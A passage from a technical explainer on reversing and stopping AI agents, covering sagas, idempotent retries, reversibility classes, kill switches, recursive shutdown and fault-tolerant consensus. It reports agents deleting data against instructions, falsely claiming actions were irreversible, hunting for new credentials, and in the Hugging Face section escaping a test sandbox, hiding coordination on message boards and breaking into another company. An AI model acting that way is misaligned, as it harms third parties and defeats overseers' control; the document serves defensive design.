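Restoring a snapshot can't undo the refunds, so the shop needs compensating actions. The classic way to organise these is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *SAGAS* because long-running transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a series of small ones that commit one by one, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

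Salem (2018) gives the exact guarantee in *Sagas*, an encyclopedia entry. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. A saga with *n* steps either completes as

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, if it fails after *j* completed steps (where *j* is less than *n*), runs as

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because each step is atomic and leaves nothing behind if it fails. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop reserves lamps at a supplier, pays a deposit and then fails to find a truck. It should recover the deposit before it releases the lamps, or it may have to dispute a deposit on an order that no longer exists.

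The lamp incident doesn't fit this pattern because no step failed. A saga would have finished successfully without running a compensation. Korth and colleagues also describe transactions that commit "erroneously", where the system detects no error and the reason to reverse them is discovered later. Compensation is still possible in these cases, but somebody has to start it.

Compensation only guarantees a valid state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns a purchase. By then, the sale may have triggered a new order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit, whether the supplier order is canceled, and whether the address stays on the list. Software can sometimes work out a compensation from the log and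 the current data, but in other cases a programmer has to define it beforehand.

The main drawback of a saga is its lack of isolation. Other people and programs can see and use each step's result as soon as it commits, even if the system later compensates for it. In the lamp incident, compensating for the steps in reverse order would make this worse. The price change came first, so the shop would correct it last, and new customers would keep paying $19 while employees dealt with 1,200 emails and refunds. The shop should suspend sales of the lamp before doing anything else.

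A compensation can fail as well. Korth and colleagues require that a compensation, once begun, must complete, because aborting it would make no sense. A database can enforce this for its own records by retrying after a crash, but the shop cannot force a customer to return $40. It can retry if the payment service is down, accept a substitute such as writing off the money, or hand the case to an employee. It also needs a record of which compensations have succeeded, because partway through, some customers will have repaid the money and others won't have.

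### Retrying without paying twice

Retrying is safe only if repeating an action does no further harm. Suppose the refund agent requests a $40 refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the customer has the money. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. The engineering article *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* describes the same problem on a travel site, where a customer who sees an error may try again and book every part of the trip twice.

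An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the price to $59" is idempotent, but "raise the price by $40" is not. A payment service can make refunds idempotent by requiring a unique key with each request. If a key arrives a second time, the service returns the earlier result and doesn't issue another refund. Compensations need the same protection, since the system may have to repeat them until they succeed.

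Rollback can defeat this protection. Once the refund agent returns to an earlier checkpoint, its context no longer includes the refund, so it may make the same request with a new key. The harness should build the key from the order number rather than having the model generate one, and keep a list of completed payments that no rollback erases. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions ACRFence, which records irreversible effects for this purpose and restricts what an agent can retry after a restore.

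### Sagas for language-model agents

Chang and Geng (2025) apply the saga to language-model agents in *SagaLLM*. Their example is a travel system in which one agent books a flight and another books a hotel. If the airline cancels the flight, existing systems may fail to detect that the hotel booking no longer makes sense. SagaLLM pairs each operation with a compensation and keeps three kinds of records outside the model's context: the bookings, a log of operations and the reasons for them, and a graph of which operations depend on which. After a failure, it uses the graph to determine which bookings to cancel and in what order. Because models are poor at checking their own work, separate agents with short contexts validate the important steps.

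Chang and Geng chose sagas over two-phase commit, in which all parties first promise to carry out a change and then do so together. Two-phase commit gives a stronger guarantee, but agents may have to stop and wait if the outcome is uncertain. Chang and Geng report that, in tests on planning problems such as getting relatives to a Thanksgiving dinner while someone watches the oven, SagaLLM respected constraints and adapted to disruptions better than models working alone. The tests measured planning, so they provide little evidence of how often a compensation would recover a real payment.

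Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *POLAR* when they tested their own simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation scheme with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The scheme raised the average task score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and industry and lowered it in eleven. It lowered all six scores of the two models that did best without protection. The retail score of the larger one, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.211. Kang and colleagues stress that they tested an adaptation rather than SagaLLM itself, and that the task score doesn't measure how much harm the scheme prevented.

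*STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to a more forgiving problem, repairing faults in cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it. The fixing agent makes a limited number of changes, which an undo agent records in a stack. The system then measures the fault's severity. If the attempt has failed, the undo agent reverses the changes, latest first, and the fixing agent can try something else from a safe state. A failed attempt must not leave the service worse off, a rule the designers call transactional no-regression.

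STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The figure compares whole systems, so by itself it doesn't show how much of the gain came from undoing failed attempts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, grades this evidence two levels below results from systems in production use. STRATUS also has two advantages over the shop. One company usually controls the settings that STRATUS changes, and a faulty service produces measurable signs such as alerts, whereas the shop's systems reported no errors while it paid out $48,000.

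### When a model writes the compensation

According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM generates its compensations with a language model when it sets up the workflow. This saves a programmer from having to foresee every case, but the model can produce a compensation that looks right but is wrong. Suppose an agent saves a customer's contact details with a tool that creates a record or updates an existing one. Deleting the record looks like the right way to undo this, but it also destroys the older details if the customer already had a record. A model that misunderstood the original task may also repeat the misunderstanding in the compensation.

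In a series of small tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that even the standard way to undo an action can remove changes that others have made since. In one test, a program created a database table, a second party added a row, and the usual undo step deleted the table. The database looked as it had at the start, but the added row was gone. In another, an agent saved a change in Git and a colleague then saved another. The undo command removed the colleague's change from the project's current version and left the agent's in place. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy also erased any edits someone had made since.

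Checking for later work first gave better results. A tool that compared three versions of a file (before the agent's edit, after it and now) could remove the agent's edit and keep a colleague's changes to a separate paragraph. If both had changed the same line, the tool left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi tested only selected cases, with changes made one after another, so they don't know how well these methods work when two people write at the same time.

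Another precaution is to have ordinary software prepare the undo. In *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew that critical steps should run through fixed scripts, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. An agent's statement that something can't be undone also needs checking. In the same article, Replit's spokesperson called the agent's false claim about the deleted database a hallucination and said that the company had since made the agent search its documentation.

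POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for a way back before the agent acts. People write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the system ignores any entry that a model drafted until a person has approved it. For each proposed call, it searches for a sequence of reversing steps *u* and scores the whole sequence by its weakest step:

score = the smallest φ(*u*) in the sequence

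Here φ is 0 for an irreversible step and close to 1 for a step that people are confident they can reverse exactly. POLAR blocks the call if no complete sequence exists or the score is below 0.80. A score above 0.80 means only that someone has listed a way to undo the call, which may never have been tested. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations, and it hurt performance most with stronger models and on retail tasks.

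### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose labeling tools in advance by how far their effects can be undone. They labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the labels.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools | Labels the reviewer agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
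| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | Can be made up for at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | 115 | 30 of 34 |

A change qualifies as R1 only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. Any tool the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

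Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in R4, but the labels aren't reliable enough to make this a useful warning about agents' tools. Waghmare and Sufi describe them as drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi was the only reviewer, and he approved most of his ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. Even so, he agreed with only 75 of the 148 labels he rated. Waghmare and Sufi don't count this as independent agreement or as a measure of accuracy.

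The disagreement is worst for R1, where it matters most because this is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi confirmed one of its 31 labels and moved the other 30 to a higher class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who would carry out the recovery, which can't be determined from a tool's name. Recovery can also depend on the software. In a browser test, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An organization that uses these classes should therefore label its own tools in its own setup and test each recovery before relying on it.

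### Destroyed copies and harm to outsiders

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers 695 reported incidents, including 42 in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy. In 22 of the 42, a person took part in each of the system's steps, and the problem was usually a false statement that kept coming back or that a company refused to correct. In the other 20, the system was acting largely by itself, and the problem was an action the agent had taken.

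Some agents destroyed the means of recovery along with the data. One user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear the cache of a single project, but it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The study concludes that an operation can be undone only if someone designed it to preserve what is needed to reverse it. A recycle bin does this, but only when the agent's commands go through it.

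In other cases the harm fell on people who had never used the agent. An agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list to see what it could do. When its user asked it to put the person back, it reported it couldn't restore their place. Restoring the agent's state would not have helped that member, who had no way to contact the agent and may not have known it existed. In the shop, the people affected are at least customers with an order number and an email address.

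### Holding an action back

Delayed execution avoids some of these problems by keeping an action in a queue for a set time, during which anyone authorised can cancel it. If nobody does, the action goes ahead without needing approval. Many email programs hold a message this way for a few seconds after the user clicks "send".

IT Brew describes a safeguard that the consultant CJ Combs built for a cleaning company. An agent reads forms about completed jobs and decides whether to update an existing record or add a new one. If it overwrites a good record, the company may pay someone the wrong amount. A second agent collects new records in a temporary store and looks for duplicates and other signs of overwriting. An employee who gets a notification can then undo the mistake. The article gives no figures on how many errors this has caught.

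The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice a problem. In the shop, the refund agent made its requests between 9:00 and 9:10, and the employee noticed the wrong price at 9:30. A fifteen-minute delay would have saved no money. With a 25-minute delay, the 600 requests made after 9:05 would still have been in the queue, and cancelling them would have saved $24,000. Any delay of more than half an hour would have saved the full $48,000, but every customer would have had to wait that long for a genuine refund.

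Related actions have to wait together. If the shop delays the refunds but not the emails, 1,200 customers will be told about refunds that never arrive. The planner must also treat a queued refund as incomplete, or it may build further work on it.

A queue doesn't prevent harm if nobody checks it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an attacker who got into a trading agent's control panel and used deceptive prompts to make the agent transfer funds. The instructions sat in a queue, but nobody noticed them until cryptocurrency worth about $106,200 had left the wallet.

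### Sorting the shop's mistakes

The shop can now sort the consequences of the wrong price by what it can still do about them.

| Consequence | Before anyone outside relies on it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $19 in the table | Restore $59 exactly | Restore $59, but keep the record of sales at $19 |
| Wrong price in the agents' contexts and shared memory | Restore a common snapshot from before 9:00, and correct whatever the agents derived from the false entry | The same, but keep the list of refunds and emails already sent |
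| Refunds | Cancel them while they are in the queue | Ask customers to return $40, or write it off |
| Emails | Cancel them while they are in the queue | Send a correction |

Under Waghmare and Sufi's standard, the price change is R1 only until a customer sees it. The refunds are R2 if the shop has decided to accept a loss of up to $48,000, and R3 if it wants the money back, because recovering it depends on the customers and their banks. The emails are R4 because the shop can tell people that the first message was wrong, but can't undo their having read it.

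This also suggests a different order of work from a saga's. The shop should suspend sales of the lamp and stop the refund and mail agents before correcting the price, so that no more customers are affected. It should then restore the agents' contexts and separate the wrong refunds from those it owed that morning. The correction email should go out last, after an employee has decided whether to ask for the money back, because the shop can't recall that email either.

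## Stopping agents once they are running

In the lamp incident, the refund agent had finished before anyone noticed the wrong price. Suppose instead that an alarm goes off at 9:04. The agent has paid 480 customers, 720 are still on its list, and the shop loses another $80 every second.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" immediately, and that this may take more than ending the agent's own process.

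### Eight steps

In the shop, a complete stop would go like this:

1. A monitor detects that refunds are running far above their usual rate.
2. An employee with the authority to stop the agents decides to do so.
3. She identifies the agents that are issuing refunds and those that act on the results.
4. She sends a stop order to the harness of each agent.
5. She revokes the agents' credentials, meaning the keys and passwords that let them use other services, and blocks their network access.
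6. She ends any sub-agents they have started.
7. She cancels the refunds and emails still waiting in a queue.
8. She confirms that no more money or mail is leaving the shop.

The monitor in step 1 can work without knowing what a lamp costs. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests routing agents' calls through a gateway, which can look for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials. A spike in refunds would reveal the error whether the lamp was wrongly priced at $49 or $19. But the gateway would miss an agent that issues one wrong refund an hour.

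Step 2 can take longer than all the others if nobody has settled in advance who decides. IT Brew gives the example of an agent included in purchased software, where the vendor or the customer's head of IT might have the final say. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which sells security software, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". The shop's refund agent would finish its list in six minutes, before even a short meeting ended. The shop should probably let many people stop its agents but only a few restart them, because a mistaken stop delays some refunds, while a mistaken restart resumes the losses.

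Step 3 is easy only if each agent has its own identity, as the NCSC recommends. If all four agents share one login, the employee can't cut off the refund agent without cutting off the others, and the payment service's log doesn't show which of them asked for the money. In the same IT Brew article, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, advises firms to list all their agents and divide them into small, separately managed groups.

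The last step is harder than it looks because a silent agent may be waiting for a file it requested from another service, or may have scheduled a job for noon. The employee should check the services that receive the agent's requests, for instance by reading the payment service's log, and try a harmless request with the revoked key to see whether the service rejects it. She also has to look for scheduled jobs, since ten minutes of inactivity doesn't rule out a job that starts in three hours.

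### Why a stop must work from outside the model

A model can ignore a message telling it to stop, though sending one seems to be the easiest way to stop an agent. Models in the AI Village ignored people who told them there was no contact list.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had the same trouble in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a computer at home. By her own account on X, she had asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program. She believed the agent had lost her instruction when the software shortened a context that had grown too long.

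The NCSC also warns of this loss. Turner reports that it advises repeating critical instructions during long tasks and not relying on prompting alone. Repeating the instruction might have saved Yue's emails, but the model would still have decided whether to follow it. Her case also shows that a working stop control is of limited use when the user is away from it. She could send messages from her phone, but she could end the program only at the computer.

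A more reliable design puts the stop in the harness. Before each tool call, the harness checks a setting that only authorised people can change. If it is set to "stop", the harness makes no further calls, whatever the model writes. A call that is already running continues unless the harness can also interrupt it. The setting must be stored where the agents can't write to it. In its report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI advises defenders to assume that models may attack the controls themselves.

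The NCSC recommends controls outside the harness that can quickly restrict an agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model. The harness needs a reply from the model to choose each new step, so without that connection the agent can't plan further. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also advises keeping the agents, their supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible. This makes it easier to cut one connection without shutting down everything else.

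Each of these cuts leaves something running:

| What the employee cuts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | New plans and new tool calls | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, and scripts on other machines |
| The connection to the model | The choice of further steps | A script that the agent has already started |
| Credentials | New requests to services that check them each time | Requests that a service has already accepted, and sessions that stay open after login |
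| Network access | Contact with other machines | Work on the agent's own machine, and jobs at outside services |
| The shop's queue | Actions that haven't left the shop | Actions that have |

The shop therefore needs to shut off the agent in several ways at once. If the employee stops the refund agent but leaves its key valid, a script the agent started earlier can keep using the key. If she revokes the key but leaves the agent running, it may look for another key, as agents did in Kaya and colleagues' database experiments.

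None of these cuts cancels an instruction that another company has already received. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that after stopping an agent, the business still has to find out whether each payment is pending, complete or possible to stop. Suppose the refund agent saves time by sending the payment service 300 refunds in one file at 9:03. At 9:04 the service is still processing the file and the agent is no longer involved, so the shop can stop the remaining refunds only by asking the service to cancel them.

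Cancelling a file requires a valid key. If only the refund agent's key can cancel it and the employee has just revoked that key, she can no longer stop the file. Incident responders need their own credentials, which are worth testing beforehand to confirm they can cancel anything the agents can start.

### Ending sub-agents

If the refund agent has started three sub-agents and given each a third of the list, stopping the refund agent doesn't necessarily stop them. On common operating systems, a program can keep running after the program that started it has closed, and the sub-agents may be on other machines.

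Sub-agents may also start sub-agents of their own. If every agent starts three others, down through four levels, one orchestrator leads to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sub-agents, only three of which it started itself. The failures that Reid and colleagues examine include populations of agents that replicate.

Recursive shutdown ends an agent together with everything it has started, directly or through others. It needs a record, kept outside the agents, of which agent started which. The system first blocks the creation of new agents, since a sub-agent might otherwise start another just after the system reads the record. It then ends every agent below the one it is stopping, waits for each machine to confirm, and compares the record with the programs still running. A running program that is missing from the record suggests that an agent found a way to start others without the harness.

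A stop order sent through the orchestrator, as tasks are, may not reach the sub-agents. The orchestrator may have crashed, or it may be the agent that has gone wrong. The order could also get lost at any level, just as a task can when an orchestrator describes it badly.

Three other mechanisms limit agents without anyone having to send an order.

If agents have a limited lifespan, the harness stops each one at a time set when it starts. With a five-minute lifespan, the refund agent would have stopped at 9:05, after paying out $24,000. The limit has to cover sub-agents too, so that an agent with ten seconds left can't start a successor with a fresh five minutes.

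A population cap limits how many agents may run at once. The rate of harm depends on that number as well as on each agent's speed. Three agents that each pay two $40 refunds a second would spend $240 a second, and 120 of them would spend $9,600. A cap of three would hold spending to $240 a second, but it wouldn't limit the total, because the agents could keep paying refunds until their lifespans or credentials ran out.

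An agent's authority can also expire. A service might issue a key that expires after 60 seconds unless renewed. To stop the agent, the shop only has to stop renewing the key. In the worst case, the key has just been renewed and the agent has the full 60 seconds left, enough for 120 refunds worth $4,800. A shorter term reduces this loss but requires more renewals, which creates more chances for one to fail.

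The protection an expiring key gives depends on who renews it. An agent that can renew its own key effectively has permanent access. Separate software should renew the key, and only after a check, for example that refunds are still running at a normal rate.

The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests that, where possible, a proxy (an intermediate server) should add the credentials to each request so that the agent never sees them. The shop could then cut off the refund agent at the proxy without waiting for a key to expire, and the agent would have no key to copy into a file where another agent might find it.

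Failures of the orchestrator or the network affect these mechanisms differently:

| Mechanism | If the orchestrator fails | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive shutdown | Still works if separate software keeps the register; otherwise sub-agents carry on | Does not reach agents beyond the break |
| Limited lifespan | Still works if each machine keeps its own timer | Still works, for the same reason |
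| Population cap | Existing agents carry on, but the number cannot grow if the harness enforces the cap | The harness must refuse new agents when it cannot reach the central count, or the total may exceed the cap |
| Expiring credentials | Access ends when the term does if the orchestrator handled renewals; otherwise renewals continue | Access ends when the term does, for faulty and healthy agents alike |

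Lifespans and expiring credentials are the most reliable ways to stop agents because they don't depend on a stop message getting through. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault may stop every agent in the shop. That is acceptable for refunds, which can wait an hour, but not for every job.

### Safe states

A system is in a safe state if it can stay there without causing further harm, even if nobody acts on it. The refund agent is in a safe state between any two refunds. If it stops there, the remaining customers wait a little longer, and the payment service's log shows who has received money.

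Other jobs have far fewer moments when it is safe to stop. Suppose a shop closes its website for the night while an agent moves 50,000 customer accounts to a new database in batches of 1,000. The agent copies each batch, checks the copies and deletes the originals. The website will read the old database until the move is complete. If somebody stops the agent after 30 batches, 30,000 customers can't log in when the site opens in the morning. If the stop comes halfway through deleting a batch, some accounts also exist in both databases, and a customer who changes her address may change it in only one of them.

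The abrupt halt caused the harm here, because the agent was working correctly and needed another hour. The designer could have prevented it by having the website check both databases during the move, so that stopping between any two batches would leave the system in a safe state. Keeping the originals until the end would also have worked, because the shop could then have gone back to the old database at any time. Either way, someone has to create the safe state before the agent starts.

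A stop for such a job should bring it to the nearest safe state, by finishing the current batch or reversing it, and halt there. A fixed script should do this rather than the agent, since the agent may no longer be behaving as expected. The script also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 seconds, after which the harness halts everything anyway. Otherwise a fault in the wind-down could keep the job running indefinitely.

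A single stop button for all agents is therefore a crude tool. At 9:04, the shop wants the refund agent to stop at once and a database migration to stop at the end of its batch. IT Brew also notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model. Bills in the US Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a way to shut them down, and using it would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

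A stop should also preserve the evidence. If the employee wipes the refund agent's machine to make sure the agent has stopped, she may destroy the list of sub-agents and the record of what the agent had sent.

### The cost of a late stop

The harm that agents do before a stop takes effect is roughly

damage = action rate × harm per action × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Propagation time runs from the decision until the last agent has stopped. For the shop's ten-minute run, the formula gives:

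2 × $40 × 600 = $48,000

If an automatic limit had halted the refunds after 60 seconds, with no decision to wait for, the loss would have been

2 × $40 × 60 = $4,800

Now suppose the same limit only alerts an employee, who takes three minutes to decide, and her order takes another 20 seconds to reach every agent. The total is 260 seconds and the loss is $20,800. Most of the loss comes from the three minutes she spends deciding, so a faster network would hardly help the shop. It would help more if she already knew that she may stop the refunds. An automatic limit saves more, though it will also interrupt some genuine refunds.

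The formula assumes a steady rate and equal harm from each action. If agents keep starting others, the rate grows while people are still deciding. If the number of refund agents doubled every minute, they would make 3,720 payments in five minutes instead of 600, given enough customers. The assumption of equal harm fails for an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted a database with a single action. Stopping an agent after such an action is too late, so the shop needs to require approval or a delay beforehand.

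### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, apparently to look for material that would help them pass the test.

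OpenAI's account allows a fairly exact timeline of when it noticed something and what it stopped:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | Nothing |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | The service, and the agents' credentials for it |
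| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Nothing |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led to an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face | All active ExploitGym runs, and most network access |
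| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the main model's family had ended | Those models |
| 25 July | OpenAI extended the shutdown | All training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found one more version from the same family | That version |

OpenAI made the wrong decision on 27 June when it let an ExploitGym run continue. Its staff knew that agents in the run were using an internal service as an improvised message board, and they could have stopped the run, but the on-call responders advised that this wasn't necessary. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

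In hindsight, the restart on 7 July was also a mistake. OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but agents reached the internet within about a day of the restart and soon had a new message board. Some of them ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier messaging, and rebuilding the service hadn't changed how that model behaved.

Detection then failed. Agents had internet access for eleven days before the alert on 19 July, and that alert concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

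Hugging Face had noticed the attack earlier but could only defend its own systems, while OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but didn't know about the attack. For such situations, the NCSC advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages, so that a victim knows whom to contact. Agents that have escaped their intended environment may reach others by routes that don't include this information, so the organisation's own network has to add it wherever it can.

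The agents' behaviour may also have made them harder to notice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring, somewhat cautiously, what it could do. An alarm triggered only by visible damage would be slow to catch such an agent.

Once OpenAI decided to act, the main part of the shutdown took hours. Early on 20 July, responders ended six groups of programs that the models had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Ending the agents alone would have left all of these in place. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Identifying every copy of the models took longest, and the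 last one was found nine days after the first shutdowns.

The agents were slow compared with the lamp incident. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. The refund agent took three in two seconds. People would have had time to intervene if they had known what was happening, although the agents may have acted much faster than average at times, and a few of their actions did far more harm than the rest.

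IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warning signs that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. There is little independent evidence on this point. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages focus on how the agents worked together. OpenAI's decision of 27 June and its response after 19 July fall outside that period, so the fullest account of both comes from OpenAI itself.

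AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident on 28 July and responded faster. Its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and the team running the test began to review the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and stopped all related tests. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning, whereas all three of OpenAI's came at a weekend. The timing may be a coincidence, but the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are there to watch.

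OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, the agents would take about 80 actions in that time. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

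OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew the outcome when it ran this test. Staff also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the run continue, so the duty to pause probably matters more than the extra alarm. That duty applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the report, so it is uncertain whether the 27 June alert would have qualified.

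## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

So far, an employee has decided when to stop the shop's agents and which state to restore. At night there may be nobody on duty, and when agents from several firms trade in a marketplace, no firm can decide for the others. The agents, or the software that runs them, then have to settle three questions together:

- May an action commit, for example the next batch of refunds?
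- Which checkpoint should every agent return to?
- Should the others exclude an agent, and if so, which one?

Disagreement on any of these causes further damage. If the refund agent rolls back to 8:59 but the mail agent only to 9:05, the mail agent has records of refunds that the refund agent doesn't. If the planner stops accepting output from the price agent but the refund agent keeps using it, the wrong price still reaches customers.

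### What counts as agreement

Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list the three guarantees of a classical consensus protocol:

- Validity: if a correct party decides on a value, some correct party proposed that value.
- Agreement: no two correct parties decide on different values.
- Termination: every correct party eventually decides.

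Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. Agents that never decide can't disagree or choose an invalid value. Agents that each follow their own proposal always decide, but they may choose different values. Agents that always return to the 3:00 backup will decide and agree, but their votes don't affect the outcome.

Validity and agreement are safety properties, which rule out bad outcomes, while termination is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. A protocol can satisfy one kind of property and violate the other.

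"Correct" here means only that a party follows the protocol. A price agent that misreads a supplier's file and then votes by the rules is still correct, so validity doesn't rule out a misread price such as $19 for a lamp. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that if a legitimate leader proposes deleting the only usable backup, a classical protocol can work as designed and repeat the deletion on every machine.

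### How many parties it takes

Suppose a group has *n* parties and up to *f* of them may crash. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains how large the group has to be. It can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the other *f* parties may have crashed. But the silent parties may only be slow, in which case *f* of those that replied could still crash afterwards. At least one party that knows the decision has to survive:

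*n* − *f* − *f* ≥ 1, so *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

Three parties can therefore survive one crash, and five can survive two. This assumes that a party either works properly or stops completely, and that a message eventually gets through if the sender keeps resending it.

A Byzantine party may lie, so one honest survivor is no longer enough. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) adapt the argument. The group again waits for *n* − *f* replies. If the silent parties are honest but slow, *f* of the replies may come from liars. The honest replies have to outnumber them:

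*n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Reaching agreement takes at least four agents in total if one of them may lie, and seven if two may. Signing messages doesn't lower these numbers, because the other agents still can't tell whether a silent agent is slow or faulty.

If every message arrives within a known time, silence reveals a fault, but without signatures the group still needs 3*f* + 1 parties to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Suppose the planner tells the refund agent to restore the 8:59 checkpoint, and the mail agent reports that the planner told it 9:05. The refund agent sees the same messages whether the planner gave two different orders or the mail agent is lying, so it can't tell which one is faulty. If agents always believe the planner, a lying planner can send them to different checkpoints, but if the refund agent believes the mail agent instead, a lying mail agent can overrule an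 honest planner.

With signatures, the mail agent would have to show the planner's signed order for 9:05. It can't forge one, and if the order is genuine, both agents can detect that the planner issued conflicting orders.

| Kind of fault | Time limit on messages | Signed messages | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | None | Not needed | 2*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine | None | With or without | 3*f* + 1 |
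| Byzantine | Known | No | 3*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine | Known | Yes | 2*f* + 1 |

### Four agents and one liar

The shop has four agents, the minimum needed to tolerate one that lies. A decision counts once it has three matching votes, which is the quorum. Any two groups of three agents share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members. At most one of those members lies, so at least one is honest, and an honest agent votes only once. Two different checkpoints therefore can't both get three votes.

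Suppose the price agent lies. The planner and the refund agent vote for 8:59, and the mail agent votes for 9:05. The price agent tells the planner it votes for 8:59 but tells the mail agent it votes for 9:05. The planner counts three votes for 8:59 and can decide. The mail agent counts two votes for each time, so it has to wait until the planner forwards the three signed votes for 8:59.

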